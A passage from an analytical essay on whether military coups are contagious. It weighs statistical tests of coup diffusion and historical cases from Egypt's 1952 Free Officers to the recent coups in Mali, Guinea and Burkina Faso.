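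Gassebner and colleagues then ran their own test on monthly data from 164 countries, using extreme bounds analysis, which repeats an estimate under many combinations of control variables. They also included a separate control for each decade. On average, if an extra tenth of the countries in a region had coups one year, the risk in each country rose by about one percentage point the next year. But the typical margin of error ran from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of 3.4. The estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero in 38 percent of their models, which fell short of their standard for a robust result. They caution that a variable that fails such a strict test may still matter.

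| Study | Countries and years | Control for time period | Effect of coups elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Thompson | World and regions, 1946–1970 | None | More coups |
| Lutz | Sub-Saharan Africa | None | More coups |
| Lunde | Africa, 1955–1985 | Only time since independence | More coups |
| Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán | 18 Latin American countries, 1900–2006 | Economic eras | Fewer coups |
| Hiroi and Omori | 146 countries, 1960–2007 | Cold War | No clear effect |
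| Gassebner and colleagues | 164 countries, 1952–2011 | Decades | Positive on average, but not robust |

Three studies found contagion without controlling for the calendar period, but the three that controlled for it found no robust sign of contagion. One would expect this pattern from Galton's problem. Miller, Joseph and Ohl noticed it in the regional studies and doubted that it was a coincidence.

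Six studies can't prove the point, however, because they also differ in other ways. The two regional studies that found contagion were both about Africa, and the one that found the opposite was about Latin America. Perhaps coups spread between young African states whose officers had trained together, but not between Latin American states.

The effect could also have changed over time. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, Chaiwat reports that coups nearby made a coup less likely, but only after the Cold War, and suggests this was because international organisations had by then begun to press seriously for democracy.

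### What a sound test needs

A test of contagion first has to measure how exposed each country was to coups elsewhere. The usual measure is a spatial lag:

spatial lag for country i = sum over all other countries j of (wᵢⱼ × coups in country j in the previous period)

The weight wᵢⱼ is the researcher's assumption about how much country j matters to country i. In the simplest version, it is 1 for countries that share a border and 0 for all others. Niger's seven neighbours had four successful coups in 2021 and 2022, one each in Mali and Chad and two in Burkina Faso. With a two-year window, Niger's spatial lag for 2023 is therefore 4, or 0.57 when divided by the number of neighbours. Gabon's is zero because none of its three neighbours had a coup in those years.

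If every other African country has a weight of 1 instead, Gabon's spatial lag is no longer zero. But if the lag only counts coups up to the end of the previous calendar year, it still leaves out the coup in Niger, 35 days before Gabon's. Researchers therefore need exact dates as well as sensible weights.

The spatial lag then goes into a model of this kind:

log odds of a coup attempt in country i in year t = ρ × spatial lag + region effect + year effect + own coup history + other controls

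Contagion would make ρ positive. The region effect allows some regions to be more coup-prone than others, which removes the false result in the example of the two regions. The year effect accounts for years when coups were more likely everywhere. Shocks that hit only part of a region, such as the jihadist insurgency in the Sahel, require other controls, such as income and armed conflict. Without them, any coups the insurgency caused in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger would look like contagion between the three countries.

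A country's own coup history matters because coups tend to recur. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that poverty and a recent coup both made another coup more likely, a pattern known as the "coup trap". Leaving out this history can also hide contagion. Suppose one country in a region of 20 has a yearly coup risk of 20 percent and the other 19 each have a risk of 2 percent. The coup-prone country will have an average of 0.38 foreign coups a year in its region, while each of the others will have 0.56, because their foreign coups include those in the coup-prone country. The country with the most coups then has the fewest around it, so foreign coups will seem to make a coup less likely. Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán guarded against this by also estimating a model that compares each country only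 with itself at other times.

These controls can hide real contagion. If Mali's coup in 2020 had encouraged officers all over the world equally, the year effect would absorb the whole increase, and ρ would be zero. The test can therefore detect contagion only if it affects some countries more than others. Controlling for the share of democracies in a region can also remove real contagion, if a coup makes the next one more likely by ending democracy in a neighbouring country.

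Coups are also rare enough that a careful test can miss a modest effect. If the yearly risk of a coup is 3 percent and rises to 6 percent after a coup nearby, a simple comparison needs about 750 country-years with such a coup and 750 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. The 1,878 country-years in the Latin American study could be enough for that. Detecting a rise from 3 to 4 percent would take about 5,300 of each, or 10,600 in all, which is more than the 7,899 in the largest yearly sample that Gassebner and colleagues list.

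## The largest statistical test of coup contagion

That sample of 7,899 country-years comes from *Are Coups Really Contagious? An Extreme Bounds Analysis of Political Diffusion*, in which Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) estimated nearly 1.2 million models of coups in 174 countries between 1950 and 2010. They concluded that the results "clearly undercut coup contagion", although they found that protests and transitions to democracy do spread. Singh calls it the most extensive study of the subject and relies on it in arguing that the recent coups were not contagious.

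Miller and his co-authors objected that earlier studies that found contagion used methods that could not distinguish it from clustering and common shocks. They also wanted a result that didn't depend on one researcher's choice of model.

### What the models compare

The models estimate whether coups abroad make a coup at home more likely, using coups from Powell and Thyne's dataset. According to the index of studies by Gassebner and colleagues, the three researchers also tested failed coups in the region separately. This is sensible because a failed coup should discourage plotters.

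They measured each country's exposure to foreign coups using spatial lags based on several measures of closeness, including trade. Suppose a country does half its trade with one partner, 30 percent with a second and 20 percent with a third. If only the second has a coup, the trade-weighted lag is 0.3. A lag based on shared borders might be zero for the same country in the same year.

They also varied the timing of the effect they tested for, which can greatly change the number of coups counted. For Niger at the start of 2023, a one-year window would include the two coups in Burkina Faso in 2022. A two-year window would add those in Mali and Chad in 2021, but only a longer one would include Mali's August 2020 coup.

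### How extreme bounds analysis works

The study runs so many models because nobody knows which other causes of coups to control for. Gassebner and colleagues found that even the most popular control, income per head, appeared in fewer than 80 percent of the 42 studies they indexed. They worried that researchers who are free to choose their controls are tempted to pick the models that support their theories. Extreme bounds analysis, which the economist Edward Leamer proposed in the 1980s, removes some of that freedom by estimating the effect under every combination of plausible choices.

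Gassebner and colleagues describe the procedure in detail. Each of their models has this form:

coup = β_M × core controls + β_F × factor being tested + β_Z × up to three other controls + error

Every model includes the same seven core controls. Gassebner and colleagues chose the variables that at least a dozen earlier studies had used: income per head, economic growth, democracy, whether the country had ever had a coup, and the time since its last one in linear, squared and cubed form. Every model also controls for the decade, the calendar month, and either the region or the country.

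They then take one of the other 59 proposed causes as the factor to test and add none, one, two or three of the remaining 58 as extra controls. This gives 1 + 58 + 1,653 + 30,856 = 32,568 possible models for each factor, and they manage to estimate almost all of them. After testing one factor, they return it to the optional controls and test the next.

The last step is to summarise thousands of estimates of β_F. Under Leamer's original rule, a researcher takes the lowest estimate minus two standard errors and the highest plus two, and calls the effect robust only if both have the same sign. Xavier Sala-i-Martin objected that almost no factor could pass, because a single odd model is enough to fail it. He proposed using the whole distribution of each estimate instead. For each model, the researcher calculates the share of the bell curve around the estimate that lies on each side of zero. For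 example, an estimate of 0.81 with a standard error of 1.03 puts 78 percent of the curve above zero. The researcher then averages these shares over all the models, and the factor passes if the average for either side is at least 90 percent.

Miller and his co-authors applied the method to one factor, foreign coups, and varied the measure of closeness and the timing as well as the controls. Their models included region and year effects. The controls they considered included income, growth, government type, armed conflict, army size and the country's own recent coups.

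### What the 1.2 million models found

The three researchers found no robust support for coup contagion in their models. According to Gassebner and colleagues, this was true whichever connections between countries the three assumed mattered most.

Some models would show contagion even if there were none. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level wrongly shows a positive effect 2.5 percent of the time and a negative effect equally often. If the models were independent, chance alone would almost always produce positive results in between 2.47 and 2.53 percent of them.

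But the models are far from independent. They all use the same few hundred coups, and two models that differ by one control will usually agree. If the 1.2 million models amounted to only ten different tests and coups did not spread, the share of positive results would be zero about 78 percent of the time and at least 10 percent otherwise. The number of models is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Running so many models is useful mainly for showing that the result doesn't depend on one choice of controls.

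Gassebner and colleagues' index lists the effect of regional coups in this study as negative but not consistently significant. A negative effect would mean that coups were less common after coups elsewhere. The sign is informative because, if coups did spread but the sample was too small to prove it, one would still expect most of the estimates to be positive.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the mostly negative estimates. The models share their data, so chance could make most of the estimates negative at once. The most coup-prone countries also have the fewest foreign coups around them, which lowers the estimates unless the models fully control for each country's own history.

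A worldwide result could also hide contagion in a single region. Sub-Saharan Africa is the most relevant region to the Sahel, and Lutz and Lunde had both reported that coups spread there. But a test confined to it would be less conclusive because the sample is smaller. Suppose the yearly risk of an attempt in Africa is 7 percent without a recent coup nearby and 10 percent with one. A simple comparison would need about 2,700 country-years, split evenly between the two cases, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. One study in the index had 2,732 country-years for the whole continent from 1950 to 2014, so sub-Saharan Africa up to 2010 would have too few.

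### Contagion among trading partners

Miller and his co-authors tested whether coups spread among trading partners, although the usual theories give little reason to expect it. An officer has more reason to follow events in a neighbouring army, or in one he trained with, than in a country that trades with his own.

If coups did cluster among trading partners, trade itself might explain it. Countries that trade heavily with each other may suffer from the same fall in prices or demand, which would be a common shock. A coup could also damage the economies of the country's trading partners, as when sanctions on Mali raised meat prices in Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal. Slow growth is one of the more reliable predictors of coups, so this damage could make another coup more likely even if the first inspired no officers abroad, which would still be contagion but not a demonstration effect.

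### Protests, strikes and transitions to democracy

Miller and his co-authors ran the same analysis on other political events to check that it could detect contagion. They found that transitions to democracy, protests and strikes all spread from country to country.

Protests and strikes are much more common than coups, so contagion is easier to detect in them. Transitions to democracy are a better comparison because they are also rare. The finding that they spread suggests that the method can detect contagion in rare events, even with controls for region and year.

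The test may also show contagion where there is none. In 1989 several governments in Eastern Europe lost Soviet backing at about the same time. A year effect accounts for worldwide changes in 1989, and a region effect accounts for lasting features of Eastern Europe, but neither accounts for a shock to one region in one year. Some of the apparent spread of democracy could therefore be the result of a common shock. If so, the null result for coups is more convincing, because regional shocks should have made coups look contagious too.

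Miller and his co-authors attribute the difference to who takes part, because they think a small group of plotters needs a foreign example less than a crowd does. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Unlike strikes, coups are violent as well as the work of an elite. If violent events with many participants also spread weakly, violence might matter as much as the number of participants. Governments may also be better at stopping a conspiracy than a crowd, although the researchers found no sign that governments were hiding contagion by dividing the army.

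Gassebner and colleagues had expected coups to behave more like the revolutions of 1989. They thought a nearby coup could give people a focal point for moving against an unpopular government.

### Foreign coups among 66 proposed causes

They could check this because they ran over three million regressions to test 66 proposed causes of coups, including foreign coups. The table compares their measure of foreign coups, the number of coups per country in the same region in the previous year, with some of the other factors, using the models with region effects. The last column gives the average share of the bell curve on the more common side of zero, which has to exceed 0.9.

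| Proposed cause | Models in which it was significant | Average share on one side of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Previous coup in the country | 99% | 0.997 |
| Government crises | 98% | 0.991 |
| Economic growth | 79% | 0.956 |
| Share of democracies in the region | 44% | 0.901 |
| Military officer as head of government | 63% | 0.863 |
| Coups elsewhere in the region | 38% | 0.706 |
| Income per head | 22% | 0.704 |
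| Democracy | 1% | 0.616 |
| Number of military organisations | 1% | 0.506 |

With country effects in place of region effects, foreign coups scored 0.721 and were significant in 35 percent of the models.

Foreign coups did about as well in this test as income per head, and many scholars regard low income as one of the main causes of coups. Singh lists low economic development among the three conditions that made the countries in the recent wave vulnerable. Dismissing contagion because it failed this test would therefore mean dismissing poverty as a cause too.

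The average estimate for foreign coups was positive in this test, but Gassebner and colleagues record the effect found by Miller and his co-authors as negative.

The most likely reason for the difference is how the studies controlled for time. Gassebner and colleagues used a control for each decade, while Miller and his co-authors used one for each year. A single control for the 1960s doesn't account for a year with unusually many coups within that decade, so a shock that lasted two or three years would look like contagion. In the earlier studies, too, the evidence for contagion weakened as researchers controlled more closely for time.

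The measures also differed. Gassebner and colleagues counted coups only within fixed regions, whereas Miller and his co-authors also tried other connections between countries. Gassebner and colleagues' margins of error may also be too narrow, because they allowed for links between one country's observations in different months but not for shocks that hit several countries together. That omission can make chance results look significant when a factor, such as foreign coups, has nearly the same value throughout a region.

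Their measure would also miss much of a rapid wave of coups. They used monthly data but counted foreign coups in the previous year. If that means the previous calendar year, the measure would miss the link between five of the eight pairs of consecutive coups from 2020 to 2023, because both coups fell in the same year, as in Niger and Gabon.

In both tests, the evidence for contagion is not robust, but the tests aren't independent. Both use Powell and Thyne's data, so they share most of their coups and any mistakes in recording them. Gassebner and colleagues also point out that a result that survives extreme bounds analysis is robust only in a narrow sense. The method varies the controls but doesn't address measurement errors or wrong assumptions about the shape of the relationship, and it gives badly chosen models the same weight as good ones.

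### What an average can miss

Miller and his co-authors had a large sample but few coups. Powell and Thyne list 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, and about 14 percent of coups happen in a year when the same country has already had one, so roughly 390 country-years, or 5 percent of the sample, had an attempt. This should be enough to detect a large effect that applied everywhere, such as a doubling of the risk after a coup nearby, but a small effect could go unnoticed.

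The test could also miss a large effect confined to a few countries. Suppose, using invented figures, that one country in ten is already close to a coup, and that a successful coup abroad raises its yearly risk from 15 to 25 percent, while the risk in the other nine stays at 3 percent. The average risk rises only from 4.2 to 5.2 percent, and a simple comparison would need about 14,000 country-years to detect that reliably. A comparison limited to the vulnerable countries would need about 500. Splitting the data by region or decade helps only if the vulnerable countries are concentrated in one of the groups. It would be better to identify them in advance, perhaps by recent government crises or coups, and test whether they react more strongly to coups abroad.

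Counting coups also leaves out how other governments responded to them. If officers are encouraged when a junta escapes punishment and discouraged when it doesn't, the two effects could cancel out in the average. Powell and Ben Hammou make this objection in Good Authority, arguing that studies which omit a coup's aftermath are unlikely to capture the conditions that lead to the next one. They also think the time windows in most tests, usually three years or less, are too short.

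Researchers could test the first objection by giving more weight to foreign coups that went unpunished. The theory shouldn't count as confirmed until they do, because the claim that coups are contagious only under the right conditions can fit almost any record of coups unless researchers specify those conditions beforehand.

### The years since 2010

The data end almost ten years before the Mali coup that began the recent wave. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with data through 2023 or later. Powell wrote on his website in December 2023 that he was studying coup contagion in depth and would say more soon. He, Faulkner and Johnson had just described the quantitative evidence as "consistently underwhelming" in a Foreign Policy Research Institute article, but they reported no new test.

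Chin and Kirkpatrick did examine the recent coups, but through a narrative account of each one rather than a statistical test. They call their conclusions tentative because they had only 11 cases and more information about the causes would emerge with time. They hoped their work would inspire large statistical studies. The coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and the failed attempt in Benin came after their study.

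Adding the missing years would not change the result much. Nine more successful coups would make little difference to an average based on the 227 from 1950 to 2010, even if contagion had caused every one of the nine after the first. A researcher could instead estimate a separate effect for 2020 to 2023, but Africa's 54 countries provide only 216 country-years in that period, with 14 coup attempts. Detecting a doubling of the risk from 3 to 6 percent would take about seven times as many country-years.

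## Delayed imitation after Egypt's 1952 coup

Most tests of contagion look for a second coup within a few years of the first. Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell argue in *Following the Free Officers* that plotters can take much longer to follow a foreign example. Their main case is the series of Arab coups that came after Egypt's in July 1952. Ben Hammou (2025) announced the article as forthcoming in *International Studies Review*.

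In their summary on allAfrica, they argue that imitators move only when the rewards seem worth the risk and they have the means to take power. The rewards depend partly on what becomes of the foreign junta, which may not be clear for years. The means depend on conditions at home, where a wary government can keep plotters from ever getting their chance. (They think the signals have reached African plotters faster since 2020.)

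### What officers abroad could see

Early on 23 July 1952, a small group of junior officers seized key sites in Cairo and arrested much of Egypt's military leadership. According to Ketchley and Wenig's *Purging to Transform the Post-Colonial State* (2023), these Free Officers had settled very little in advance. They promised reforms and a return to barracks, but had not decided what to do with the king. They asked a former prime minister to lead a civilian cabinet and set up a Revolutionary Command Council to oversee it. Less than two months later, they replaced him with General Muhammad Naguib, their nominal leader. Lieutenant Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser, who actually led the group, won full control only in March 1954.

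At first, officers in Baghdad or Amman had little to imitate. They knew that an Arab army had removed its king, but not whether the new rulers would last or what they would do with power. Nasser's prestige grew later, above all through the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt and then withdrew under American and Soviet pressure. Ben Hammou and Powell argue that plots against the region's other monarchies multiplied as his influence grew.

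### Signs of imitation

| Coup | Years after Egypt's | Signs of imitation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1958 | 6 | The plotters called themselves Free Officers and replaced a monarchy with a republic | Iraq's army had its own history of coups, in 1936 and 1941 |
| Yemen, September 1962 | 10 | The plotters were admirers of Nasser, and Egyptian troops arrived within days | Egypt acted as a sponsor, not only an example |
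| Sudan, May 1969 | 17 | Free Officers took power and formed a Revolutionary Command Council | Sudan's army had already seized power in 1958 |
| Libya, September 1969 | 17 | Free Officers overthrew a king and formed a Revolutionary Command Council | Officers in neighbouring Sudan had taken power about three months earlier |

The shared name shows that the plotters knew about Egypt's coup and thought the association would help them. The councils are better evidence because officers also copied a way of governing. Ketchley and Wenig note that this kind of council spread across the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. They also describe Egypt's coup as a model for copycats, but that description is not independent support because they partly rely on a 2022 working paper by Ben Hammou and Powell.

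Iraq fits the theory's second condition well. In July 1958 the government ordered troops to Jordan by a route that took them through Baghdad, and officers used them to seize the capital. The coup's leader, Abd al-Karim Qasim, took power much as Nasser had, but he never set up a command council, and he soon quarrelled with Nasser over joining Egypt and Syria in a single state, which Qasim opposed.

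Egypt eventually sent tens of thousands of soldiers to Yemen to defend the new republic against the deposed ruler's supporters. The openDemocracy opinion article *Why is military coup in Saudi Arabia possible* argues that Egypt's coup mattered abroad because Egypt could force its agenda on other states, whatever that agenda was. If that is right, the Egyptian case is a poor guide to Mali, which has a far smaller army and far less money.

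The countries also shared some grievances. Hagerdal (2021) describes the extreme violence that British and Italian forces used against nationalists in Iraq and Libya in the 1920s, and contrasts this with the experience of the Gulf monarchies. Resentment of foreign domination could have turned officers in both countries against their kings without help from Nasser. This explanation works less well for northern Yemen, which no European power had colonised.

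### Foiled plots in Jordan and Saudi Arabia

If Nasser's success inspired plotters, they should also have appeared in monarchies that survived. In *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) looked for them in regional newspapers, memoirs, histories and declassified British and American documents from 1949 to 1968. They found 14 coup attempts, plots and rumours in Jordan and 11 in Saudi Arabia. Earlier datasets included only four of the Jordanian cases and one of the Saudi cases.

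Several plots had clear links to Egypt. In May 1955 the Saudi authorities uncovered a plot by Egyptian-trained officers to kill members of the royal family and establish a republic. The Egyptian government itself was implicated in a plot in April 1957. In 1963 alone, Jordan's monarchy uncovered at least four plots by officers who sympathised with Nasser.

The dates that Ben Hammou and colleagues give make a rough test of the theory possible. The table counts every case in their lists.

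| Period | Jordan | Saudi Arabia | Both countries, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1949 to Egypt's coup | 3 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Egypt's coup to the Suez invasion | 1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Suez invasion to the end of 1968 | 10 | 8 | 1.5 |

As the theory predicts, plotting became more common after Suez rather than straight after the coup. However, the numbers are small. If the rate had been constant over all 20 years, there would still have been about a 17 percent chance of at least 18 of the 25 cases falling after Suez. One of the 18 was Crown Prince Faisal's removal of the Saudi king in 1964, a struggle within the royal family. British and American officials, who saw Nasser as a threat, may also have looked harder for plots once he was famous.

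Jordanian officers were plotting before Egypt's coup. In 1951 Colonel Ali Abu Nuwar and other Arab nationalists planned to put Prince Talal on the throne by force, while the commander of the palace guard was plotting on behalf of Talal's brother. Both groups wanted to choose the king, whereas the Saudi plotters of 1955 wanted to abolish the monarchy. Egypt's coup may have changed what plotters wanted more than it created new plotters. The shared names and councils fit that explanation equally well, but copying the style of a foreign coup is contagion only if it also makes a coup more likely.

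The chain may not have started in Egypt either. *Coups, Coup-Proofing, and Regime Formation in Egypt and Syria* cites the historian Ahmad Hamrush, who suggests that Nasser was obsessed with the fate of Husni al-Zaim and Sami al-Hinnawi, who each seized power in Syria in 1949 and lost it within months. If Hamrush is right, at least one coup leader studied coups abroad, though Nasser may have learned from them mainly how easily officers lose power.

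### The dispute over time windows

Powell and Ben Hammou point out in Good Authority that Egypt's coup would appear to have influenced nobody if a test used a window of three years or less. This is a fair criticism of many tests, but Miller, Joseph and Ohl tried windows of one, two, five and ten years in their large study. A ten-year window is long enough to link Iraq's coup to Egypt's but much too short to link Sudan's or Libya's.

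Yemen's 1962 coup is a borderline case. One version of their ten-year window ends the day before a coup, which leaves Egypt's coup out by about two months. Another ends with the previous calendar year, so Yemen's window starts at the beginning of 1952 and includes Egypt's coup.

Even so, the test by Miller and his co-authors could miss the kind of contagion that Ben Hammou and Powell describe, because it gives equal weight to a coup by a future icon and one by an officer who lasted four months. Ben Hammou and colleagues count five successful coups in Syria in the ten years before Iraq's. If only Egypt's coup inspired others, including the Syrian coups would dilute its measured effect. Miller and his co-authors did look for contagion separately in each region and each decade and found no significant effect, but for that check they counted coups over only two years.

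A longer window, however, can leave researchers with hardly any unexposed cases to compare with the exposed ones. Suppose a region has ten countries, each with a 3 percent chance of a successful coup every year. With a one-year window, each country has a 24 percent chance of counting as exposed to a coup elsewhere in the region. That chance rises to 94 percent with a ten-year window and 99 percent with a 17-year window.

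Short windows would also capture more of this wave than the Egyptian dates suggest. Libya's coup came just over three months after Sudan's, and the two countries share a border. Officers allied with the Baath, an Arab nationalist party, took power in Iraq in February 1963 and in Syria a month later. A one-year window would include both pairs, though it would link Libya to Sudan rather than to Egypt. So if this wave was contagious, conventional tests should have detected at least part of it.

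### Can the theory be wrong?

A theory that allows any delay is hard to refute, and the two conditions make it harder. If no coup follows, a defender of the theory can say that one of the conditions was missing or that the imitators need more time. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure both conditions before they knew whether a coup had occurred.

They could do without a time window by tracking how well foreign juntas are doing:

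exposure of country i in year t = sum over foreign juntas j of (wᵢⱼ × standing of junta j in year t − 1)

As before, wᵢⱼ is the assumed importance of country j to country i. A junta's standing could depend on its popularity abroad, how securely it holds power and how other governments treat it. Nasser's score for the same coup would have been modest in 1953 and high in 1957.

If Ben Hammou and Powell are right, the number of plots should rise and fall with this exposure. Attempts should rise mainly where plotters also have the means, for example where they command troops near the capital and no foreign force protects the ruler. Iraq in 1958 meets those conditions, at least in hindsight. A junta that collapses or becomes an embarrassment should attract few imitators, even if its coup was recent. It would count against the theory if plots were no more common when foreign juntas were thriving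 than when they were failing.

In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt in six days and captured the Sinai peninsula. The defeat could serve as a test of the theory, since it should have made Nasser's example less attractive. Ben Hammou and colleagues list no plots in Jordan or Saudi Arabia in 1967 or 1968, which fits that expectation, although Jordan had already gone without one since July 1963. But two of the four coups in the sequence, those in Sudan and Libya, came two years after the defeat. Nasser may have remained popular, or the defeat may also have discredited the governments those officers overthrew. Both explanations are plausible, but neither follows from the theory, and someone who accepted them after the event could explain almost any result.

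Ben Hammou and Powell chose the Free Officers because people often cite them as an example of contagion, and a coup gets that reputation partly because others seem to follow it. A case chosen this way can show that officers sometimes imitate a coup years later, but not how often they do, because it leaves out the successful juntas that nobody copied.

Deciding which coups count as followers is also a matter of judgment. Ketchley and Wenig's examples of revolutionary coups include Syria in 1963 and Algeria in 1965, neither of which is in Ben Hammou and Powell's sequence. The sequence also omits the coup by Sudan's senior generals in November 1958, four months after Iraq's. There may be good reasons for each choice, but selecting the followers after the fact can easily make the coups look more closely connected than they were.

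The countries most at risk of a similar coup in 1952 were the five other independent Arab monarchies: Iraq, Jordan, Libya, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. By the end of 1969, officers had overthrown three of these monarchies. This is probably the best simple argument that Egypt's example mattered, but nobody knows how many of the five would have fallen if the Free Officers had failed.

### The East African mutinies of 1964

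Soldiers can also copy each other within days. On 20 January 1964, troops in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, detained their British officers and demanded higher pay and African commanders. Ugandan soldiers mutinied on 23 January and Kenyan soldiers on 24 January, with similar complaints. All three governments asked Britain for help, and British troops soon put the mutinies down.

The order of events and the similar demands make it likely that news from Tanganyika influenced the soldiers in Uganda and Kenya, although the revolution in nearby Zanzibar on 12 January might have unsettled all three armies at once. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. If three armies each mutinied once in the same year on random dates, the chance that all three would do so within five days is about 1 in 2,200. A shared cause is more plausible, because all three armies had grown out of the same colonial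 regiment, the King's African Rifles, and still had British officers after independence. But the soldiers' grievances had existed for months or years, so they don't explain why the mutinies happened in the same week.

Coups do not necessarily spread in the same way. Mutineers want something from a government that stays in office, while coup-makers want to replace it and must then hold on to power. The soldiers in Tanganyika extracted promises almost at once, so soldiers elsewhere soon learned whether a mutiny was worth the risk, while Nasser's admirers had to wait years to learn the same about a coup. A mutiny over pay is more like an armed strike, and Miller, Joseph and Ohl found that strikes do spread between countries.

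A mutiny can also turn into a coup, as the one at Kati did in 2020, so a series of mutinies could lead to coups in several countries even if no officer meant to copy a foreign junta. None of the three East African mutinies became a coup, and all three governments survived.

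## Evidence of links between the coups in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon

The coups in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon are too few for a good statistical test of contagion, so the alternative is to examine each one for signs that its leaders were following an earlier coup abroad. None of these officers showed their imitation as openly as Nasser's imitators, who called themselves Free Officers.

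There are a few signs of links between the coups in Mali, Guinea and Burkina Faso. Guinea's coup leader had probably met Mali's, and Burkina Faso's had studied with Guinea's. Chin and Kirkpatrick, who describe these countries' coups up to 2022, call the evidence of contagion circumstantial. For Niger and Gabon, the case for a link with an earlier coup abroad still rests on timing.

### Four grades of evidence

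| Grade | What it consists of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A coup comes soon after one in another country | Chance or a shared cause could explain it |
| Public reference | Coup leaders cite the earlier coup or its makers | They may only want a flattering comparison |
| Personal contact | The plotters already knew the makers of the earlier coup | Officers from different armies often meet for other reasons |
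| Material help | The makers of the earlier coup gave money, weapons, information or promises | Both sides have reason to hide it |

Material help is the strongest evidence that an earlier coup contributed to a later one, and timing is the weakest. Contact and help are evidence of influence only if they came before the later coup, because officers who have taken power have good reason to befriend a neighbouring junta whether or not it inspired them.

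### Mali, August 2020

Mali's coup of August 2020 started the wave. Africa's previous successful coup had been in Sudan, 16 months earlier.

The crisis in Mali began in April 2020, when the constitutional court threw out parliamentary election results in 31 districts and President Keïta installed his own candidates. Mahmoud Dicko, a popular conservative imam, led tens of thousands of people in protests over corruption, the economy and the government's weakness against jihadists. Regional mediators proposed a government of national unity but refused to ask Keïta to resign, and the protesters would not accept anything less.

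On 18 August Colonel Malick Diaw, deputy head of the Kati camp, and Colonel Sadio Camara, a former head of its military academy, led a mutiny at the camp that reached the capital the same day. Goïta, who commanded special forces in central Mali, soon emerged as the leader. The five officers who first appeared on television were all mid-ranking, and the heads of the armed services did not support them. Their spokesman condemned Keïta's "political clientelism and family management of state affairs".

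If these officers were copying anyone, it was probably other Malians. Chin and Kirkpatrick describe the mutiny as a replay of the events that led to Mali's 2012 coup, when soldiers thought the government was giving them too little support against Tuareg rebels.

According to The Daily Beast's *Mali Coup Leaders Seized Power Days After Returning From Military Training Camp*, the leaders of the coup in Mali had been training in Russia. That doesn't show that Russia helped them, any more than Goïta's training in the United States, France and Germany shows that those countries did. Even if Russia had encouraged the coup, that would not be contagion.

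### Guinea, September 2021

President Alpha Condé changed Guinea's constitution to stay in office, and in October 2020 he won a third term in a flawed election. More than 400 of his opponents then went to prison.

Condé may have been following the example of Niger's president Mamadou Tandja, who overrode his country's constitution in 2009. In *Military Power Grab in West Africa*, Abdoulaye (2025) traces a series of attempts to evade term limits in French-speaking West Africa to Tandja, and lists Condé among the presidents he inspired. Another was Mali's Amadou Toumani Touré, who gave up the idea after soldiers overthrew Tandja in early 2010. If Abdoulaye is right, presidents copied this abuse from each other, so officers in several countries could have had the same grievance without being influenced by coups elsewhere.

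Condé's third term helps explain why crowds cheered his fall, but the special forces had a more personal quarrel with the government. Condé had chosen Mamady Doumbouya, a former French legionnaire, to create the unit in 2018. It had about 300 men and a base in central Conakry, the capital. According to Africa Confidential's *Sidelined legionnaire grabs the reins* (2021), Doumbouya complained to a French military conference about how hard it was to get resources, which infuriated the defence minister, Mohamed Diané. Because of doubts about the unit's loyalty, Diané had it moved to Forécariah, near the border with Sierra Leone. A decree of 1 June 2021 then created a rival rapid-intervention battalion.

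On 5 September Doumbouya's men drove about 100 kilometres back to Conakry in some fifty vehicles and met no resistance on the way, according to *GUINEE. Situation après le coup d'Etat du 5 septembre 2021* (2021). Two senior gendarmerie commanders appeared beside Doumbouya afterwards. Africa Confidential reports that commanders had begun to fear international prosecution as the security forces killed more protesters, and that parts of the army may have been considering a coup for some time.

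Doumbouya therefore had strong motives unrelated to Mali. Mali could still have influenced events indirectly. The decree creating the rival battalion came eight days after Goïta, another special forces commander, carried out his second coup. If Guinea's government created the battalion as a precaution because of Mali, it may have provoked the coup it feared by threatening an officer who could fight back. But Africa Confidential doesn't suggest this, and the quarrel with Diané is enough to explain the decree.

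After taking power in Guinea, Doumbouya publicly quoted the Ghanaian coup leader Jerry Rawlings as saying that when elites crush the people, "it is up to the army to give the people their freedom". However, Rawlings had seized power in 1981, so his example can't explain why Guinea's coup happened in 2021. Doumbouya may have wanted to associate himself with a charismatic and widely known soldier. None of the statements that Chin and Kirkpatrick quote from coup leaders in Mali, Guinea and Burkina Faso mentions a recent coup in a neighbouring country.

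### Burkina Faso, January 2022

In November 2021 jihadists killed 49 gendarmes and four civilians at a camp in Inata, Burkina Faso, the country's worst loss of security forces until then. People were outraged to learn that the gendarmes had gone without food for two weeks before the attack, and protesters called on President Kaboré to resign. He reshuffled the army's senior ranks to strengthen his support. In early December he put Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba, a counter-terrorism commander, in charge of the military region that covers the capital.

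Seven weeks later, on 23 January, soldiers mutinied. They wanted more troops and training for the war, better care for the wounded and for the families of the dead, and new army and intelligence chiefs. The next evening soldiers detained Kaboré, and Damiba emerged as head of the new junta. Singh argues that this was the only successful coup of 2021 and early 2022 that clearly fits the pattern of soldiers overthrowing a government over how it was fighting insurgents.

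The January 2022 coup in Burkina Faso has the best evidence of a personal link. Its leader, Damiba, had studied at the École militaire in Paris with Doumbouya, who had seized power in Guinea less than five months earlier. Chin and Kirkpatrick consider it plausible that Damiba was inspired by his former classmate, but they know of no direct communication between the two before the coup. They cite Engels's *Transition now* (2022), which explains the coup mainly through Burkina Faso's own history of strikes, coups and constitutional referendums.

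Messages between Damiba and Guinea's coup leader from the months between their coups would be much stronger evidence. Without them, the shared course shows only that Damiba had a better chance than most officers to learn from Guinea.

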